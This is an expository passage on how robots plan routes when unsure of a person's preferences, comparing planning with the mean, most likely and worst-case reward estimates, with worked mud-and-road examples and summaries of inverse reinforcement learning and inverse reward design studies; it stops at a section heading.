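# Planning robot routes when the robot is unsure what people want: risk-aware planning under reward uncertainty

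## How a robot can be unsure what a person wants from a route

Risk-aware planning under reward uncertainty is a group of methods for choosing a robot's route when the robot has only partial evidence about what the person it works for cares about. The robot, which may be a delivery cart, a farm vehicle or a truck driving off-road, can often measure the ground well enough to list the possible routes. But it doesn't know how the person weighs one nuisance against another, such as how much extra driving she would accept to keep the vehicle out of the mud or off the lawn. The methods draw on path planning and on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an objective from behaviour that at least roughly pursues it.

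The evidence usually fits more than one description of what the person wants. Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) give each description a probability, but Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) point out in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that these methods then plan for only one, either the average or the most likely. Risk-aware planners keep all the descriptions and look for a route that is still acceptable if one that is unfavorable to it turns out to be true.

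### Routes, costs and weights

A path planner searches for the route with the lowest total cost. For ground vehicles, the robot typically lays a grid over the surrounding terrain and gives each cell a number, the cost of driving through it. Engineers call this grid a costmap. The cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its cells. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a current off-road system of this kind. Its map is 100 metres on a side, with 40-centimetre cells. For each possible path, the planner adds up the cell costs, a term for the remaining distance to the goal, and a prohibitive penalty if the vehicle would exceed a cell's speed limit.

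The search itself is well understood. Choosing the numbers in the cells is harder, because, as Triest and colleagues note, they depend on what the robot can manage and on what its operator prefers, as well as on the shape and type of the terrain. One common recipe describes a route by its features and puts a price on each. A feature is a measured property of the route, such as metres of mud. Its weight is how much the person minds each unit. The cost is then a weighted sum:

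cost of a route = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) built costmaps for a simulated ground robot in a village with grass, asphalt and mud. They multiplied each terrain's weight by a map of where that terrain lay and added the results to get a costmap, which a planner searched for the lowest-cost path. A weighted sum like this can represent complicated preferences because, as Brown and colleagues observe, the features may themselves be complicated functions of the robot's situation that a neural network has learned on another task.

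A person's objective is the rule that scores routes for her. Much of the literature on learning from people writes it as a reward function, where higher is better, while path planners use a cost function, where lower is better. Flipping the sign converts one into the other. The routes below are all scored by cost.

Only the ratios between weights affect which route wins. Doubling every weight doubles every cost and leaves the ranking alone, so one weight can serve as the unit. On ground with nothing but road and mud, setting the weight of road to 1 reduces the whole objective to one number, *w*:

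cost = metres of road + *w* × metres of mud

A person with *w* = 2 would drive up to two metres on road to avoid one metre of mud. Someone with *w* = 0.5 minds mud half as much as road, perhaps because the road has traffic.

### Why the evidence fits many sets of weights

Suppose the robot watches a driver cross a strip of mud 10 metres wide, when going round it would have added 15 metres of road. If she always takes the route she prefers, then 10 metres of mud are no worse for her than 15 metres of road, so 10*w* is at most 15 and *w* is at most 1.5. Every weight from 0 to 1.5 fits what the robot saw. Watching her drive a hundred more times on dry road would not narrow the range, since none of those drives involves a choice between road and mud.

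Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), named this problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal for a large set of reward functions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that even infinite data from sources such as demonstrations and comparisons often fits several reward functions equally well. Some of that ambiguity is harmless. For example, the robot doesn't need to know whether the driver's weights are (1, 2) or (10, 20), because both produce the same routes. Ambiguity becomes a problem when the candidate reward functions agree on all the ground the robot has seen but disagree on the ground it is about to cross.

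The kind of evidence a robot has affects which candidate objectives it can rule out. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of evidence as a choice from a set of options and ask which objectives would make that choice sensible. They illustrate this with a small grid world containing a rug, where the robot does not know how much weight to give to going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching a goal.

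In a comparison, the person sees two routes and picks one. With a weighted-sum objective, the choice divides the space of possible weights in half. The robot keeps the half in which the chosen route is better and discards the other. When Jeon and colleagues compare a path over the rug with a path around it, choosing the path around it rules out every objective under which the rug is good. Both paths end at the goal, so the robot remains as unsure as before about the weight on reaching the goal.

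A demonstration is a choice from all the paths the person could have driven, so it rules out more of the possible weights. Some of the alternatives never reach the goal and others touch the edge of the rug, so one drive round the rug gives information about all three weights. But nobody lists the alternatives, so the robot has to assume which routes the person had in mind, and a wrong assumption leads to wrong weights.

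In a correction, the person pushes the robot off its path while it is moving. The robot treats the push as a choice among all the pushes she could have given, and works out how each would have bent the rest of the path. In the rug world, a correction narrows the range of possible weights for the rug, much as a demonstration does. It doesn't narrow the range for the goal, because every bent path still ends at the goal.

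A robot can be unsure what a designer wants even when she has written the reward by hand, because she chose the weights with particular terrain in mind. Weights that work on grass and dirt don't determine the right weight for a terrain she never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as one more observation of what she wants.

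*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the term "feasible set" for the objectives consistent with a piece of evidence. When the robot has several pieces, it keeps only the objectives that are in every feasible set, so combining different kinds of evidence can resolve ambiguity that each kind leaves on its own.

Ellis and colleagues measured this uncertainty in their simulated village. A human operator drove the robot almost entirely on asphalt to convey a preference for roads over grass. The area had no mud. The robot then considered 64 candidate objectives, every combination of four possible values for each of three terrain weights. On a scale where 0 means certainty and 1 means an even spread over the possibilities, its uncertainty was practically 0 for asphalt and 0.981 for mud. Its uncertainty about grass was almost as high,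 at 0.974, because the robot could tell from the driving that grass was worse than asphalt but not by how much.

### From a set of candidates to probabilities

A feasible set either includes or excludes each candidate objective. Real drivers are sometimes hurried or distracted and take a route that suits them badly, so excluding objectives that don't fit their choices could rule out the right one. The set also doesn't show which of the remaining candidates are more plausible. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead gives each candidate a probability by combining prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions.

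The tool is Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate before it has seen anything. It multiplies each prior probability by how likely the observed behaviour would be if that candidate were the true one. Then it rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(*w* | evidence) = P(evidence | *w*) × P(*w*) ÷ P(evidence)

The probabilities on the left are the posterior. Computing P(evidence | *w*) requires a model of how people choose. Jeon and colleagues use a standard model in which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward, and a separate parameter sets how reliably the person picks the best option. If the person is perfectly reliable, the model rules out objectives entirely, as the feasible set does. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the objective, the robot can combine them, such as a demonstration and a later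 correction, by multiplying their likelihoods.

The driver at the strip of mud might have *w* = 0.5, *w* = 2 or *w* = 12, with equal prior probabilities. Crossing has a cost of 10*w* and going round has a cost of 15. With *w* = 0.5, crossing is clearly better (5 against 15), so we assume she crosses 90% of the time. With *w* = 2, it is slightly worse (20 against 15), and we assume she crosses 45% of the time. With *w* = 12, it is much worse (120 against 15), and we assume she crosses 15% of the time, only when she is in a hurry or not paying attention. If the robot sees her cross, the priors cancel out, and dividing 0.90, 0.45 and 0.15 by their sum of 1.5 gives posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

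The percentages are invented, and the accuracy of the result depends on the assumed model of how the driver chooses, but the pattern is typical when there is little evidence. The robot treats *w* = 0.5 as the most likely objective but also assigns a one-in-ten chance that the driver loathes mud. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the usual argument for keeping all three numbers, which is that a single estimate of the reward from a limited set of demonstrations fails to capture the uncertainty and noise in the data.

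### Reward uncertainty and outcome uncertainty

Robots are also unsure what will happen to them. This is easy to confuse with being unsure what a person wants, because the same mathematics is often used for both. For example, a cart might have to cross 40 metres of mud to deliver a parcel.

Outcome uncertainty means the robot doesn't know what will happen when it acts. For example, an operator may have told a robot cart that a metre of mud counts as two metres of road, but the cart doesn't know whether its wheels will grip or it will sink halfway across. Reward uncertainty means the robot doesn't know what the person wants. The cart may have crossed the mud every day for a month without slipping, but if the operator has never mentioned mud, it doesn't know whether they mind hosing down the wheels each evening.

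Uncertainty about the ground and uncertainty about what the operator wants behave differently over repeated trips. If the cart has a one in ten chance of sinking on each trip, about ten crossings in a hundred go wrong, and the average is a fair summary of the hundred. If there is a one in ten chance that the operator hates mud, either all hundred crossings are bad or none are, at least until she speaks up. Asking her would settle whether she hates mud, but not whether the wheels will grip.

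Much of the work on cautious navigation concerns uncertain outcomes. In *When Information is Worth the Risk*, a simulation study of hazardous exploration (2026), a robot may fail at any cell it visits because of a hazard there or an unrelated mechanical fault. A failure ends the trip, so the robot misses whatever it would have observed further on. *RCSP* (2026), a method for navigating among moving obstacles, samples possible futures and scores each command by its average risk over the worst fraction of them, where risk means low clearance or a breach of safety. Planning under reward uncertainty can use the same kind of average, but takes it over candidate objectives while holding the robot's path fixed.

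Brown and colleagues classify uncertainty about the reward as epistemic risk, which comes from lack of knowledge, and uncertainty about how the robot's actions turn out as aleatoric risk, which comes from chance. These terms from statistics fit imperfectly, since a robot can also lack knowledge of the odds that it will sink. For route planning, it is more useful to distinguish uncertainty about what the person wants from uncertainty about the world.

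Off-road systems often mix uncertainty about the terrain with uncertainty about what the operator wants. Triest and colleagues describe some methods that track uncertainty in perception, such as whether a dark patch is mud or shadow, and others that track uncertainty in the learned cost function. Both produce a spread of possible costs for each cell, which the planner has to reduce to one number. The costmap then no longer shows whether a cell has a high cost because the sensor data was ambiguous or because the operator's wishes were unclear.

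The robot can also become confused earlier, while it is learning what people want. People who judge risky behaviour tend to give rare disasters more weight than their probability warrants. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, ran each possible action 50 times to see the range of outcomes, and had artificial users choose between actions. Some users weighed outcomes strictly by their probability, and others overweighted rare bad ones. A learner that assumed strict weighing did best with the first group, but with the second it chose noticeably worse actions than a learner that modelled the overweighting, apparently because it had misread fear of a rare collision as a difference in what the users valued. Tung, Wu and colleagues call the results preliminary, and no humans took part. The same confusion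 can arise with the cart. An operator who avoids mud only because the cart might sink makes the same choices as one who dislikes mud, and a robot that confuses the two will keep making detours after someone has fitted better tyres.

### Three routes across a field

In a small example, the operator wants a vehicle on the far side of a muddy field, and three routes lead there. The robot knows each route's length and how much of it is mud, and every route is passable, so there is no outcome uncertainty. Its posterior over *w* is the same as for the strip of mud: *w* is 0.5 with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.3, and 12 with probability 0.1.

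| Route | Road | Mud | Cost if *w* = 0.5 (probability 0.6) | Cost if *w* = 2 (probability 0.3) | Cost if *w* = 12 (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 m | 40 m | 60 | 120 | 520 |
| Middle | 90 m | 10 m | 95 | 110 | 210 |
| Long | 150 m | 0 m | 150 | 150 | 150 |

A robot that plans for its most likely objective assumes *w* = 0.5 and takes the short route, at a cost of 60. If *w* is 2, the middle route has the lowest cost, though only by 10. If *w* is 12, the long route has the lowest cost by a wide margin, and that cost doesn't depend on how much the operator minds mud. The short route has the lowest cost for any weight below about 1.7, the middle route from there up to 6, and the long route above 6. According to the robot's own probabilities, there is a 40% chance that the operator would have picked a different route from the short one.

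The cautious rules for choosing among such routes rest on three ideas:

- Worst-case planning chooses the route whose cost under its least favourable candidate objective is lowest.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the tail fraction, which is a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.
- Regret is how much more a route costs, under a given candidate objective, than the cheapest route for that candidate.

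### Two separate design choices

The robot's designer chooses how it obtains its posterior and, separately, which rule turns that posterior into a route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat these as distinct problems, devoting most of their paper to inferring the posterior and an appendix to planning with it. Brown and colleagues' method accepts any posterior, whether it comes from demonstrations or from a hand-written reward.

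A robot can also apply opposite planning rules to the same posterior. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018), Dylan Losey and Marcia O'Malley had a robot learn from a person's corrections, then used the resulting uncertainty to plan in both a risk-averse and a risk-seeking way. When the robot was unsure of the person's preference about a feature, the risk-averse plan reduced the robot's exposure to that feature and the risk-seeking plan increased it. When the robot had little uncertainty, a risk-sensitive plan was almost the same as a risk-neutral one.

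Separating the posterior from the decision rule helps explain why a robot chose badly. If the vehicle drives through 40 metres of mud and the operator is angry, the posterior may have given *w* = 12 too little probability, or the rule may not have accounted for a probability that was about right. A more cautious rule would not help if the posterior had left out *w* = 12 altogether.

The two choices constrain each other in one case. A robot that has only a feasible set cannot compute an average or a CVaR, because both need probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli work in this setting, and they say they guard against the worst case because they have no probabilities.

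## The case for planning with a single best estimate

A robot with a posterior over objectives can reduce it to a single objective and plan as if the person certainly held that one. This is simple and fast, and weights fitted this way have predicted real drivers' routes well. And if the goal is the lowest expected cost, planning for the mean objective gives the same route as planning with the whole posterior.

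### Fitting one set of weights to a driver

Many sets of weights fit the same driving, so a robot that wants a single set needs some principle for choosing. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the driver's average feature counts, such as her average metres of mud per trip. Many patterns of driving share those averages. The method picks the pattern with maximum entropy, which is the one that adds no preference among routes beyond what the averages require. Under that pattern, cheaper routes are exponentially more likely:

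P(route) = exp(−cost of route) ÷ (sum of exp(−cost) over all routes)

Two routes with equal costs get equal probabilities, and a route whose cost is one unit lower than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The weights' sizes now matter as well as their ratios, because larger weights make the modelled driver more consistent.

To fit the weights, the procedure compares the model's driving with the real driver's and adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap:

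change in weight ∝ model's average feature count − driver's average feature count

Suppose the driver at the 10-metre strip of mud crosses it on 6 trips out of 10 and otherwise drives the extra 15 metres of road, so she averages 6 metres of mud per trip. The weight of road is fixed at 0.1 per metre, and the weight of mud starts at 0.01. With these weights, the model predicts that she crosses on about 8 trips out of 10 and averages 8 metres of mud, so the procedure raises the weight of mud. It stops at about 0.11, where the model also predicts 6 crossings in 10 trips.

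As Ziebart and colleagues point out, a model that matches the driver's average features does as well as she does, whatever her true weights are. This is because a route's cost is a weighted sum of its features, so two ways of driving with the same average features have the same average cost under any weights. But the guarantee holds only on the terrain used for training, and only for a robot that varies its routes as she does. A planner that always takes the lowest-cost route, with the same fitted weights, would cross the strip 10 times out of 10.

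The method predicted real drivers' routes better than a model that picked the fastest route. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They fitted weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest from each trip's start and destination. On average, 78.8% of the distance on the predicted route matched the route the driver took, against 72.4% for the fastest route. At least 90% of the distance matched on 53% of trips, against 43% for the fastest route.

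### One costmap and a fast search

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that a reward built from features carries over to other places with the same features. The robot can then make a costmap of a new field as soon as it has mapped the terrain there.

A single costmap also suits the way path planners search. When two partial routes reach the same cell, the planner keeps the one with the lower total and discards the other. This is safe because the rest of the journey adds the same amount to either total. If the robot instead scores each whole route by the candidate objective on which it does worst, the discarded partial route might have belonged to the best route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear programming for that version of the problem because a route's worst-case score may not break down into a score for each step.

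Ellis and colleagues prefer to settle on one reward function before the robot is deployed, because this saves computation in the field and leaves a record that engineers can trace. But their costmap is cautious and assigns low rewards to terrain whose weight is uncertain. The convenience of a single costmap is therefore a reason to reduce the posterior to one set of weights, but it doesn't determine which set to use.

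### Why expected cost equals cost under the mean objective

The argument for the mean is stronger. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of candidate *k*, let *w*ₖᵢ be that candidate's weight on feature *i*, and let *f*ᵢ be the amount of feature *i* on a route. The route's expected cost is the probability-weighted average of its costs under the candidates:

expected cost = Σₖ *p*ₖ (Σᵢ *w*ₖᵢ *f*ᵢ)

The amounts *f*ᵢ don't depend on the candidate, so the order of the sums can change:

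expected cost = Σᵢ (Σₖ *p*ₖ *w*ₖᵢ) *f*ᵢ

The bracket is now the average weight on feature *i*, so the right-hand side is the route's cost under the mean objective. The two sides are equal for every route, so the same route minimises both.

In the muddy field, the mean weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1. The short route has an expected cost of 40 + 2.1 × 40 = 124, the middle route 90 + 2.1 × 10 = 111, and the long route 150. A robot that plans for the mean objective therefore takes the middle route, while one that plans for the most likely objective takes the short route. The difference comes from the candidate *w* = 12, which contributes 1.2 of the 2.1 even though its probability is only 0.1. Without it, the other two candidates would average *w* = 1, and the short route would have the lowest expected cost, at 80 compared with 100 for the middle route.

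The result also holds when the robot's actions have random outcomes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts a proof by Ramachandran and Amir to show that maximising expected return under an uncertain reward is equivalent to maximising return under the expected reward. If the cost is a non-linear function of the weights, the planner can still average the resulting cost of each cell, but not the weights themselves, since that can give the wrong answer.

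*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that planning for the mean also minimises expected regret. A route's regret under each candidate is its cost minus the cost of the best route for that candidate, and the amount subtracted is the same whichever route the robot takes. In the field, that amount averages 84, so the expected regrets are 40, 27 and 66, which rank the routes in the same order as the expected costs.

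Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept the equivalence and treat it as a reason to plan differently, because averaging discards the uncertainty they had worked to infer. A defender of planning with the mean would answer that a robot minimising expected cost has no further use for that uncertainty on the current trip.

### Keeping the belief and still averaging

The uncertainty can still be useful on later steps, when the robot learns more. In *Incorporating Human Path Preferences in Robot Navigation with Minimal Interventions*, Peltzer, Asmar and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot that doesn't know its destination or which way a person wants it to go around obstacles. The person occasionally indicates a direction. The robot maintains a joint belief over goals and path preferences, and updates it by assuming that the person is exponentially more likely to indicate directions that lead to shorter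 permitted paths.

To keep the updates manageable, the method extends the obstacles' edges into lines that divide the free space into regions. A path preference is a choice of which neighbouring region the robot should enter next. Each direction the person gives updates only the preference for the robot's current region, together with the goal, so the number of combinations to check doesn't grow with the number of regions.

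The planner then maximises expected reward, with 50 points for reaching the goal, 15.5 for a preferred move between regions and −18 for a move the person didn't want. It replans after each step, but its simulated futures include no further human input, so each plan is close to one made for the average reward under the current belief.

On the simplest map, a robot that simply obeyed directions succeeded in 67% of runs when it received one at each of 30 time steps, compared with 55% for the belief-based planner. When directions came every 10 steps, the first robot's success rate fell to 33%, while the belief-based planner's was 41%. A third robot, which inferred only the goal, succeeded in 17% of runs. It tended to become overconfident because it treated a detour around an obstacle as evidence about the destination.

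These results support keeping a belief about both the path and the goal, but they aren't a test of the averaging, because Peltzer and colleagues included no risk-averse planner. They also wrote the path preferences into the maps, and no people took part.

### Most likely or average

*MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) makes the best-known case for using the most likely reward function instead of the mean. The mean averages over every reward function in the posterior, including many under which the observed behaviour would make no sense, so it can contradict the demonstrations. The most likely reward function is a single point in the posterior, so this averaging doesn't affect it.

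An example with five states in a row shows how planning with the mean reward can go wrong. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The left end gives a reward of 0.1 and the right end gives 1, so the expert always tries to move right. The learner has to infer these two rewards from the expert's choice in every state. Even with a prior centred on the true values, a learner that plans with the mean reward chooses the return action when it is at the left end. A learner that plans with the most likely reward makes the same choice as the expert in every state.

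In larger grid worlds, Choi and Kim report that the most likely weights were consistently better than the mean. Their results support this where both methods had the correct prior. With a uniform prior, the mean weights were closer to the truth in all four comparisons, although the most likely weights still produced better behaviour in three of them. In a simulated car race, an expert who liked speed needed about 20 steps to finish. The policy from the most likely weights needed about 25, and the policy from the mean needed about 33.

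The proof about expected cost doesn't rule out such results, because a route that is best on average over the posterior can be worse for the true objective. But when the true weights come from the learner's prior, an exact posterior mean should do at least as well over many trials. So the losses with the correct prior probably come from errors in the posterior. The sampling method may not have converged, or the assumed noise in the expert's choices may not have suited an expert who chose perfectly.

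The most likely objective has its own weakness, because it depends on how the designer divides up the candidates. Suppose the designer of the field robot replaces *w* = 0.5 with three candidates, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, each with probability 0.2. The robot's beliefs about mud have hardly changed, and the mean is still 2.1, but the most likely candidate is now *w* = 2, with probability 0.3, so the robot switches to the middle route.

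The most likely candidate can leave out some of a task's requirements. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) had a robot learn the rules for setting a dinner table from 30 demonstrations. For example, the bottom plate in a stack has to go down before the one above it. The robot learned 25 candidate specifications, written in a logic that can express order over time, and the true one was only the fourth most likely.

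Shah and colleagues define four criteria for acting on such a belief. The robot can satisfy the most likely specification, satisfy as many specifications as possible, or maximise the total probability of those it satisfies. They call the last of these "minimum regret", though it is an average over the belief. Under the fourth criterion, the robot drops the least likely specifications up to a set risk level and averages over the rest. They tested all of these except the second on the table, with 20,000 simulated runs each:

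| Criterion | Specifications used | Different orders of placing the objects | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 10,215 | 10,080 |
| Average over the whole belief | 25 | 1,962 | 3 |
| Average, risk level 0.1 | 4 | 4,253 | 5 |
| Average, risk level 0.3 | 3 | 4,882 | 13 |

On a real robot arm, the criterion that used only the most likely specification failed in 8 of 20 runs, while the other criteria failed in none. That specification lacked one of the true ordering rules. Averaging over specifications helped because the robot could usually obey several at once by following a stricter order, though this made its behavior less varied.

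When specifications conflict, averaging does not protect the less likely ones in this way. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, one specification has probability 0.8 and is incompatible with two others, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15. The averaging robot always satisfies the first and violates the other two.

### Whether caution belongs inside the cost

Defenders of the mean can appeal to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under uncertainty. The theory holds that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. That function should already reflect how bad each outcome is, so an additional penalty for risk would count the same harm twice.

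For the operator with *w* = 12, the short route costs 520 because she would accept 520 metres of road to avoid it. The possibility that *w* = 12 already contributes 52 of the route's expected cost of 124. A cautious robot that takes the long route instead of the middle one raises the expected cost by 39 to remove a one-in-ten chance of a cost 60 higher. If the costs are right, it is hard to see how this benefits the operator.

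The costs may be wrong because her annoyance grows faster than the total. Under the theory, the remedy is to change the cost function. If annoyance grows with the square of the total cost, the expected values are 33,520 for the short route, 13,455 for the middle and 22,500 for the long. The middle route is still best, but the short route drops from second place to last.

This reply loses some of the mean's advantages. A squared total is not a sum of cell costs, so the robot can't reduce it to one costmap by averaging the weights. The robot also can't learn the curve from the driver's choices between routes whose costs she knows, because squaring doesn't change how she ranks them.

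### The missing scale

The overall scale of a person's weights, which doesn't affect how she ranks routes, is also hard to learn from behaviour. In the choice model that Choi and Kim use, doubling the rewards and halving the expert's reliability parameter leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the robot can't distinguish someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly from someone who cares a little and chooses carefully.

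For a single objective this is harmless, but an average across candidates depends on how large each one's costs are. The field example set the cost of a metre of road to 1 for every candidate. Setting the cost of a metre of mud to 1 instead would give *w* = 0.5 a road cost of 2 per metre, *w* = 2 a road cost of 0.5, and *w* = 12 a road cost of about 0.08. Each candidate ranks the routes exactly as before, and the probabilities are the same, but the expected costs now favour a different route:

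| Route | Expected cost if road is the unit | Expected cost if mud is the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 124 | 94 |
| Middle | 111 | 132 |
| Long | 150 | 204 |

The expected-cost argument requires a common scale across people, which the driving evidence doesn't supply. A metre of road uses the same fuel for everyone, which could be a reason to use road length as the unit. But if the person with *w* = 0.5 dislikes traffic, a metre of road isn't the same nuisance for her as for the others. The case for regret partly addresses this gap.

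Planning with the most likely objective avoids this problem because it doesn't compare costs between candidates, so *w* = 0.5 favours the short route in either unit. Shah and colleagues avoid it by scoring every specification as either satisfied or violated, which makes the gap between success and failure the same size for each. Averaging also avoids a related problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that adding a constant to a feature on every route doesn't change which route has the best expected reward, but it can change which route a worst-case planner chooses.

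### One operator and many trips

A common reason for minimising expected cost is that high and low costs average out. They do for a manufacturer with a thousand customers whose tastes match the posterior. If all their vehicles take the middle route, the average cost will be close to 111. But a single customer with *w* = 12 has a cost of 210 on every trip, 60 more than on the long route.

Defenders of expected utility theory can accept this and keep their rule, because the theory doesn't rely on luck evening out. Repeating the same trip a hundred times multiplies every route's expected cost by a hundred, so the middle route still ranks first. This reply assumes that the hundredth muddy trip is no worse than the first. An operator might forgive one muddy trip but get rid of the robot after twenty, and the planner should then score the whole series of trips together. If muddy trips get worse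 as they add up, the planner should be more cautious about what the operator wants than about whether the wheels will grip, since a wrong guess about her wishes repeats on every trip.

### Terrain missing from the training ground

The single estimate is weakest on terrain that was missing from the training area. Maximum entropy IRL changes a feature's weight only when the model's routes and the driver's routes differ in how much of that feature they contain on average. If the area had no mud, both averages are zero and the weight for mud stays at its initial value. If the area had mud and the driver avoided it, the model's routes would have crossed some of it, and training would have raised the penalty for mud.

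Ellis and colleagues describe a robot trained on grass, dirt and road that later encounters water. Maximum likelihood leaves the weight for water at its starting value, so the robot drives into it. They later tested the same weakness with mud and a simulated Warthog robot. A different starting value might have kept the robot out of the water, but they note that this wouldn't solve the general problem.

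In the field, a robot trained only on dry road would choose its route according to the weight a programmer gave mud before training. If that weight started at 0 or equal to the weight for road, the robot would take the short route through the mud. If it started at 10 times the weight for road, the robot would take the long route around it. Fitting procedures that penalise large weights can make this worse, because they push a weight that no data supports towards zero, where the robot has no reason to avoid mud.

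A Bayesian robot that plans for the mean has a similar problem. If it has no evidence about mud, its posterior for the mud weight is the same as its prior, so the costmap uses the prior's mean. The designer may have chosen that mean carefully, but the planner treats a cell marked 2.1 the same way whether the number comes from a hundred muddy drives or from a guess.

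## The case for guarding against the worst plausible objective

A worst-case planner treats those two cells differently. If a hundred muddy drives have narrowed the weight of mud to between 2.0 and 2.2, the planner charges 2.2 per metre. If 2.1 is the average of a guess that runs from 0.5 to 12, it charges 12. Between routes, it picks the one whose highest cost under any candidate objective is lowest:

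chosen route = the route that minimises [ maxₖ (cost of the route under candidate *k*) ]

In the muddy field, the highest cost is 520 for the short route, 210 for the middle one and 150 for the long one, so the robot takes the long route. The rule doesn't use the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it also works for a robot that has only a feasible set or doesn't trust its posterior. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same rule under the name reward-robust reinforcement learning.

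The long route guarantees the operator a cost of at most 150, as long as her true weight is among the candidates. But the short route would probably be better for her, because with probability 0.6 she barely minds mud, and in that case the long route's cost is 90 higher.

### How much depends on the harshest candidate

Only the harshest of the three candidate weights, *w* = 12, affected that choice. If the harshest weight were 5 instead, the middle route's highest cost would be 140 and the robot would take that route. The robot's choice switches at *w* = 6. As long as *w* = 12 is in the set, its probability doesn't matter, whether it is one in ten or one in a million.

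In practice, robots often store a posterior as a list of samples, and the number of samples then affects how cautious they are. Ten samples from the field posterior have a 65% chance of including *w* = 12, and fifty have a chance above 99%. An engineer who adds samples to make the posterior more accurate also makes the robot more cautious, perhaps without meaning to.

Guarding against the worst case can fail when the set of plausible rewards is unbounded. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example with three actions in which every policy has an infinitely bad worst case among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, so all policies tie. In the field example, the planner would still choose the long route because it has no mud. But if every route crossed some terrain whose penalty had no upper limit, the planner would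 have no basis for choosing.

The choice of cost unit also affects the worst case, even more than it affects the mean. If the unit is a metre of road, the harshest candidate is the person who hates mud. If the unit is a metre of mud, the harshest candidate is the person with *w* = 0.5, because each metre of road now costs her 2. The highest costs become 120 for the short route, 190 for the middle and 300 for the long, so the cautious robot drives straight through the mud. The designer must therefore decide how to compare different people's costs before "worst case" has any meaning.

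### A written reward as evidence

The best-known argument for planning this way comes from inverse reward design, a method developed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to drive on grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same driving on grass and dirt, so the robot should treat both as equally plausible accounts of what she wants, even though she wrote only one.

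The method turns this into a probability. Its assumption is that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the setting where she designed it. Written with costs:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(−β × average true cost of the resulting drives in training)

The robot plans drives on the training map using the weights the designer wrote, and averages the features of those drives. It then scores the averages with a candidate for the true weights. The parameter β represents how much the robot trusts the designer. At β = 0 it learns nothing from her weights, and at a very high β it assumes that she wrote one of the best rewards available.

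Suppose the training map has a 5-metre strip of grass, and going round it adds 8 metres of dirt. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot across or one that sends it round, and she writes the second. If each metre of dirt carries a penalty of 1, going round has a total penalty of 8. Her true penalty for a metre of grass might be 1, for a total of 5 to cross, or 3, for a total of 15. Under the model with β = 0.5, the probability that Alice writes the second reward is 97% if her grass penalty is 3 and 18% if it is 1. If both penalties were equally probable at first, the probability that hers is 3 is now 84%. With β = 0.1, it would be only 61%.

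Neither drive contains lava, so Alice's reward doesn't change the robot's prior over the penalty for lava. A worst-case planner sets that penalty at the upper end of the prior instead of at its average.

Getting from this model to a posterior requires a normalising constant, which in the example was a sum over only two possible rewards:

P(true weights *w* | written weights) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(−β × cost under *w* of the drives in training) ÷ *Z*(*w*)

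*Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written. Without this sum, a candidate that gives every drive a small penalty would look like a good explanation of anything she wrote. But the sum has infinitely many terms if her weights can take any value, and each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One of them, Sample-Z, draws a limited number of possible rewards, plans for each on the training map and adds up the results. They found that including the candidate *w* among the samples helped.

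MaxEnt-Z sums over the routes the robot could have driven instead of over the rewards Alice could have written, and raises the result to the power β. This makes the posterior the same as that of maximum entropy IRL, as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the driving that the written reward produces. A larger β means that the robot trusts the designer more, and is equivalent to more demonstrations.

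The inference does not require the robot to plan for the worst case afterwards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) adapts the same observation model to a designer who writes a separate reward for each of several training environments. It treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward, and the robot then plans for the mean reward.

### The Lavaland tests

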